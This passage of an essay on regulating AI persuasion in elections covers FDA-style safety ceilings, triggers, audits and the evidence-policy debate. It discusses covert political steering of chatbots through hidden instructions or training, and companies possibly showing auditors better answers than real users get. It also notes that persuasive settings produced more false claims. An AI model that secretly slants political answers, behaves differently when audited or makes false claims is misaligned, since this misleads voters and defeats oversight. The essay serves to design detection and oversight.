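The rule can go badly wrong when the imagined harm is enormous. Anyone who values the harm from a stolen presidential election at $10 trillion can justify spending $1 billion on a measure with just over a 0.02% chance of preventing half that harm. No feasible study could distinguish that chance from zero. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* that probabilities of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most tasks) mean little, because nobody has past data to check them against. This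 objection is weaker for persuasion, since researchers have measured the effects of hundreds of campaigns, but it still applies to forms of persuasion that nobody has tried. An authority should at least show how its decision changes under several plausible probabilities.

### A ceiling on the possible effect

Regulators can also set a ceiling on an effect and require the company to show that the effect is below it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did this for diabetes drugs. It had been approving them mainly because they lowered blood sugar, reasonably expecting that this would prevent later complications. The trials were short and included few people with heart disease, so they gave little information about heart attacks.

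*FDA's New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety* (Turner, 2020) describes how this changed. In May 2007, an analysis that combined earlier trials estimated that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone raised the risk of a heart attack by 43% (95% confidence interval 3% to 98%). The FDA's advisers voted 22 to 1 to keep the drug on the market, but in 2008 the agency issued guidance for all new type 2 diabetes drugs, even those that showed no sign of harming the heart.

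The guidance used the risk ratio, the rate of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease among people taking the drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. A ratio of 1 means no difference. A background document that the FDA (2018) prepared for its advisers reproduces the limits:

- If the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 1.8 or more, the company had to collect more data before applying for approval.
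- If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug, but the company generally had to run another trial after launch to bring it below 1.3.
- If it was already below 1.3, the company generally did not need another trial.

The estimate itself also had to be reassuring. A ratio of 1.5 would not do, even with an upper limit below 1.8.

A ceiling determines how much evidence a company needs. For a trial with equal groups that gives a harmless drug a 90% chance of passing, the number of heart attacks, strokes and deaths it must record is roughly

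*E* = 4 × ((1.96 + 1.28)/ln *L*)²

where *L* is the ceiling and ln the natural logarithm. A ceiling of 1.8 requires about 122 events, and 1.3 requires about 610. SUSTAIN-6, a trial of the drug semaglutide designed to meet the looser limit, was to continue until it had at least 122. Before the guidance, the research programmes for three other drugs had recorded 40, 38 and 18 events, too few to meet even the looser limit reliably. Their later trials recorded 1,222, 1,302 and 621.

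By October 2018 companies had completed eight such trials, and none found a higher risk of these events. Some drugs protected the heart. *Incretin analogues as cardiovascular agents* reports that the interval in SUSTAIN-6 ran from 0.58 to 0.95. The trials also revealed harms that the ceiling did not cover, including more hospital stays for heart failure with one drug and more amputations with another.

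Experts still disagreed about the rule. Evidence-Based Diabetes Management's *After FDA Panel Vote, Some See Next Generation of Cardiovascular Safety Trials* (2018) reports complaints that the trials cost too much and held back new drugs. Steven Nissen, the cardiologist behind the 2007 analysis, replied that weaker standards were unlikely to make drugs cheaper. The FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019) records that the advisers voted 10 to 9 to keep the requirement for every new drug. Many advisers favoured a single limit before approval, such as 1.5. Sharma, Pagidipati and colleagues (2020), *Impact of Regulatory Guidance on Evaluating Cardiovascular Risk of New Glucose-Lowering Therapies*, report that a separate group of experts wanted to keep only the 1.3 limit. Ten years of data had not settled where to set the limit, because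 that depends on how much possible harm people will accept.

In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the limits. In its replacement draft, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), the agency asks for more patients and longer use before approval, including at least 600 patients with heart disease, and for further evidence when a particular concern arises. By then rosiglitazone had been largely cleared. The FDA restricted it in 2010, lifted the restrictions on prescribing in 2013 after a re-examination of trial data, and dropped its remaining special conditions in 2015. Turner concludes that the original alarm was probably mistaken, though he is not neutral, having told the FDA's advisers in 2007 to give the analysis no weight.

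The FDA's limits were useful even though the alarm behind them was probably false, because they made companies collect evidence that nobody would otherwise have had. But the limits also allowed a lot of possible harm. If three patients in 100 have a heart attack or stroke in a year, a risk ratio of 1.3 means nine more patients in every 1,000 do each year.

A ceiling on vote shifts would be much harder to enforce. Tightening the limit from 1.8 to 1.3 required five times as many events, but tightening a vote ceiling from one point to a tenth of a point would require 100 times as many people. Nobody can look up how a participant voted, either, whereas hospitals record heart attacks. A very large company might be able to test against a ceiling of one point. That would guard against landslides, but not against a changed result in a close race.

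Authorities could more easily limit how much a model persuades people in a conversation. They might require a company to show that a new model shifts a yes-or-no opinion by at most five percentage points more than its predecessor, a test that needs about 1,800 people per group. But this would repeat the FDA's original problem. Persuasion in a survey is a stand-in for influence on an election, as blood sugar was for heart health, and a good result on the stand-in does not guarantee a good result on the real outcome.

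### Triggers that need no measured effect

An authority can also tie duties to things it can observe before anyone knows how many votes have changed. One possible trigger combines a model's tested persuasiveness with its reach. A trigger based on persuasiveness alone would cover almost every leading company. In the contest between AI and humans run by Hackenburg and colleagues, the strongest persuaders were Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6, followed by models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 462*). These included GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so a trigger that covered only the newest models would miss some of the most persuasive ones.

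Reach separates models better than test results do. Say one model shifts opinion by 10 percentage points in tests and discusses politics with 2 million people a month, while another shifts it by 12 points and reaches 20,000. Multiplying the shift by the reach gives 200,000 possible converts for the first and 2,400 for the second. These figures are far from forecasts, but they are good enough to decide which company should have to run a proper trial.

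Undisclosed intent is a second trigger for action. An employee who tells an assistant to favour a candidate leaves a record of the instruction, and often messages about it. An authority that finds these can act even if the instruction persuaded nobody, much as it can punish a failed attempt at fraud. The trigger needs a narrow definition, because every chatbot has some instructions about politics, and instructions to present both sides or link to the official list of polling stations are harmless. The definition could cover instructions to favour one side that the company does not disclose to users. A company can also steer a model through training, and then there may be no single instruction to find.

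Auditors can then look for the steering in the chatbot's answers, and finding it would be a third trigger. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors who repeatedly ask it the same questions could notice when its answers become more political. They also argue that a company wanting a larger effect would have to raise its subject more often or argue more forcefully, and either would make the steering easier to detect.

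An audit needs far less data than a trial because it measures what an assistant says instead of how that affects people's opinions. In an eight-week experiment, the steered assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. If an ordinary assistant did so in 0.5%, auditors could reliably detect the difference with about 400 comparable conversations from each. Detecting the one-point shift in opinion that the instruction may have caused would take about 43,000 survey responses.

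Auditors who check many topics will raise false alarms. If they test 1,000 topics at the 5% level, about 50 will look slanted by chance even if none are. Testing those 50 again with new questions would leave two or three false alarms.

A real change in the answers may also have a harmless cause. If a government announces a basic income scheme, any good assistant will start to mention it. If the company has kept the previous version of the assistant, auditors can check whether the news explains the change by giving that version access to the same news and asking it the same questions.

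Judging whether answers were slanted to begin with is harder than detecting a change. Equal praise for two parties doesn't show neutrality if one has just been caught lying about its budget. A partial solution is to describe the same policy twice, attribute it to a different party each time, and compare the answers. This detects favouritism between parties but not a preference for the policy itself.

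Companies might give auditors better answers than they give everyone else. Auditors can make this harder by using accounts with ordinary-looking histories and by comparing the answers they get with a sample of those real users got. Since an audit doesn't measure persuasion, it is much better grounds for ordering a correction than for claiming that an election was unfair.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

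People disagree about how long governments should wait for evidence on AI risks in general. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that policymakers should hold risks to a high standard of evidence if they pursue "highly committal" policy. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, goes further and wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of older computer systems.

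Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard can stop anyone from gathering the evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on what went wrong. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and a risk that has not yet materialized leaves no record. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

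They also criticize Bommasani's group because five members had company ties that the article did not disclose, and they compare calls for more evidence about AI to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. The comparison shows that an industry can abuse a demand for proof. It is a much weaker argument that AI persuasion is dangerous, because tobacco companies were disputing substantial evidence of harm, whereas there is little evidence either way about AI's effect on elections. An alarm can also be wrong, as the rosiglitazone case shows.

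Their most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that ignorance may be a good reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules. They propose 15 process measures, including risk assessments by outsiders, reports on how people use a system after its release, and protection for whistleblowers.

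The two sides disagree less than they appear to. A duty to keep records is hardly "highly committal", and all 17 members of Bommasani's group have since called for testing before release, more disclosure, monitoring after release and legal protection for outside researchers. The two sides still differ over how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what AI systems may do.

Both positions are compatible with requirements that get stricter as the evidence gets stronger. For persuasion, the first step could require large chatbot companies to keep dated copies of their chatbots' instructions and old models, count how often people discuss politics with the chatbots, and permit outside audits and trials. Legislators could specify in advance which results would move a company to the next step and what other consequences would follow. A company would then know that a slanted answer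 would lead to a correction and a public notice, not a sudden ban.

Logs of political conversations show what people think about their government, and a government could misuse them. Requiring such logs is therefore riskier than some other process rules, such as registering large models, whose downside Casper and colleagues regard as practically negligible. The law could require companies to keep full copies of the instructions they give their models, since these contain nothing about users, but let them report conversations only as totals. Trials should require the participants' consent or, where a company only withholds a feature, an independent ethics review.

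Some critics think the focus on persuasion is a mistake. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, thinks AI is unlikely to significantly shape election results in the near future, and worries more about a steady loss of trust in institutions. Lai and colleagues warn that policies made without measurement could make things worse. An official who announces without proof that chatbots swung an election may damage confidence in the result more than the chatbots did. This risk is a good reason to prefer rules about conduct, which an authority can enforce without judging who would otherwise have won. Keeping records is still worthwhile, because they would help to correct a false alarm.

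### Objections to restricting persuasion

People are supposed to change their minds when they hear good arguments, and in the experiments AI persuaded best when it offered facts and evidence. A chatbot that convinces someone with accurate passenger numbers for a tram line is taking part in ordinary politics. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, considers a gloomier possibility, in which each side searches for convenient facts and invents more when it runs out, until facts lose their value, though he does not expect it to go that far.

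Even so, the most persuasive settings in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also produced the most false claims, so a persuasive model is not necessarily an honest one. The objection is a sound reason to reject any rule that punishes a company simply because its model is convincing, but not to reject rules against false claims or against secretly instructing a model to choose only the facts that help one side.

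Restrictions also burden speech, including the freedom of users to ask what they like. A company that fears a penalty may have its chatbot refuse every question about politics. If 200,000 people ask where to vote and the refusal keeps 1% of them at home, the rule prevents 2,000 people from voting, which could easily be more than the number of votes the persuasion would have changed. Any assessment of the rule should count those lost votes. Duties to disclose instructions and correct hidden ones burden speech much less than limits on what a chatbot may discuss, although a hostile government could still use audits to pressure a company whose answers it dislikes. Independent auditors, published methods and a right to appeal to a court would reduce that danger but not remove it.

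A third objection is that small effects cancel out when many chatbots push in different directions, but they cancel only partly. If ten equally popular chatbots each move the vote by 0.1 points in a direction chosen at random, the typical total is 0.1 × √10, or about 0.3 points. That is well below the full point they would produce by all pushing the same way, but about three times the effect of one chatbot. There may not be ten independent pushes, because a few companies hold most of the chatbot market. Opponents also have no reason to respond to a company that steers its users secretly. Cancellation therefore justifies lowering the estimate of harm, but not setting it at zero.

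Critics of precaution ask when a restriction would end. It could expire on a fixed date, perhaps after two elections, unless the authority publishes new evidence for keeping it. Keeping it until AI persuasion is known to be safe would make it permanent if no trial can show that. An expiry date would also give the authority a reason to permit good trials. The law should specify in advance how precise a trial must be for its result to count. Otherwise, a company could collect many tiny trials that find nothing and present them as proof of safety.

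The FDA's experience with new diabetes drugs suggests how much reassurance regulators can realistically expect. Eight clean trials in a row could not show that harmful drugs were rare. Even if 31% of the drugs had raised the risk to the heart, and every trial had given the right answer, there would have been a 5% chance of that result. The FDA nevertheless replaced a rule covering every drug with one triggered by signs of trouble, and an authority could do the same for chatbots after a run of clean audits.

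### Matching the measure to the evidence

The thresholds below are one reasonable way to apply these arguments. They require more evidence when a wrong decision would do more harm, and only a lasting ban requires a measured effect.

| Measure | Evidence it could reasonably require |
|---|---|
| Keep old instructions and models, count political conversations, admit auditors | A large number of users |
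| Label AI-generated political advertisements | Proof that AI made the content |
| Test a model's persuasiveness before release | Plans to release it widely as a chatbot |
| Run a withholding trial | High tested persuasiveness combined with wide reach |
| Disclose and remove a hidden political instruction | The instruction itself, or internal messages about it |
| Explain or correct slanted answers | Two audits with different questions that find the same slant, and no innocent explanation |
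| Suspend a feature for a limited time before an election | Expected harm above the cost under several plausible assumptions, and a fixed end date |
| Permanently ban a persuasive technique that is neither deceptive nor concealed | Field trials that together show an effect above a size set in advance |
| Annul an election | Proof of serious unlawful conduct, and records showing that it reached enough voters to have changed the result |
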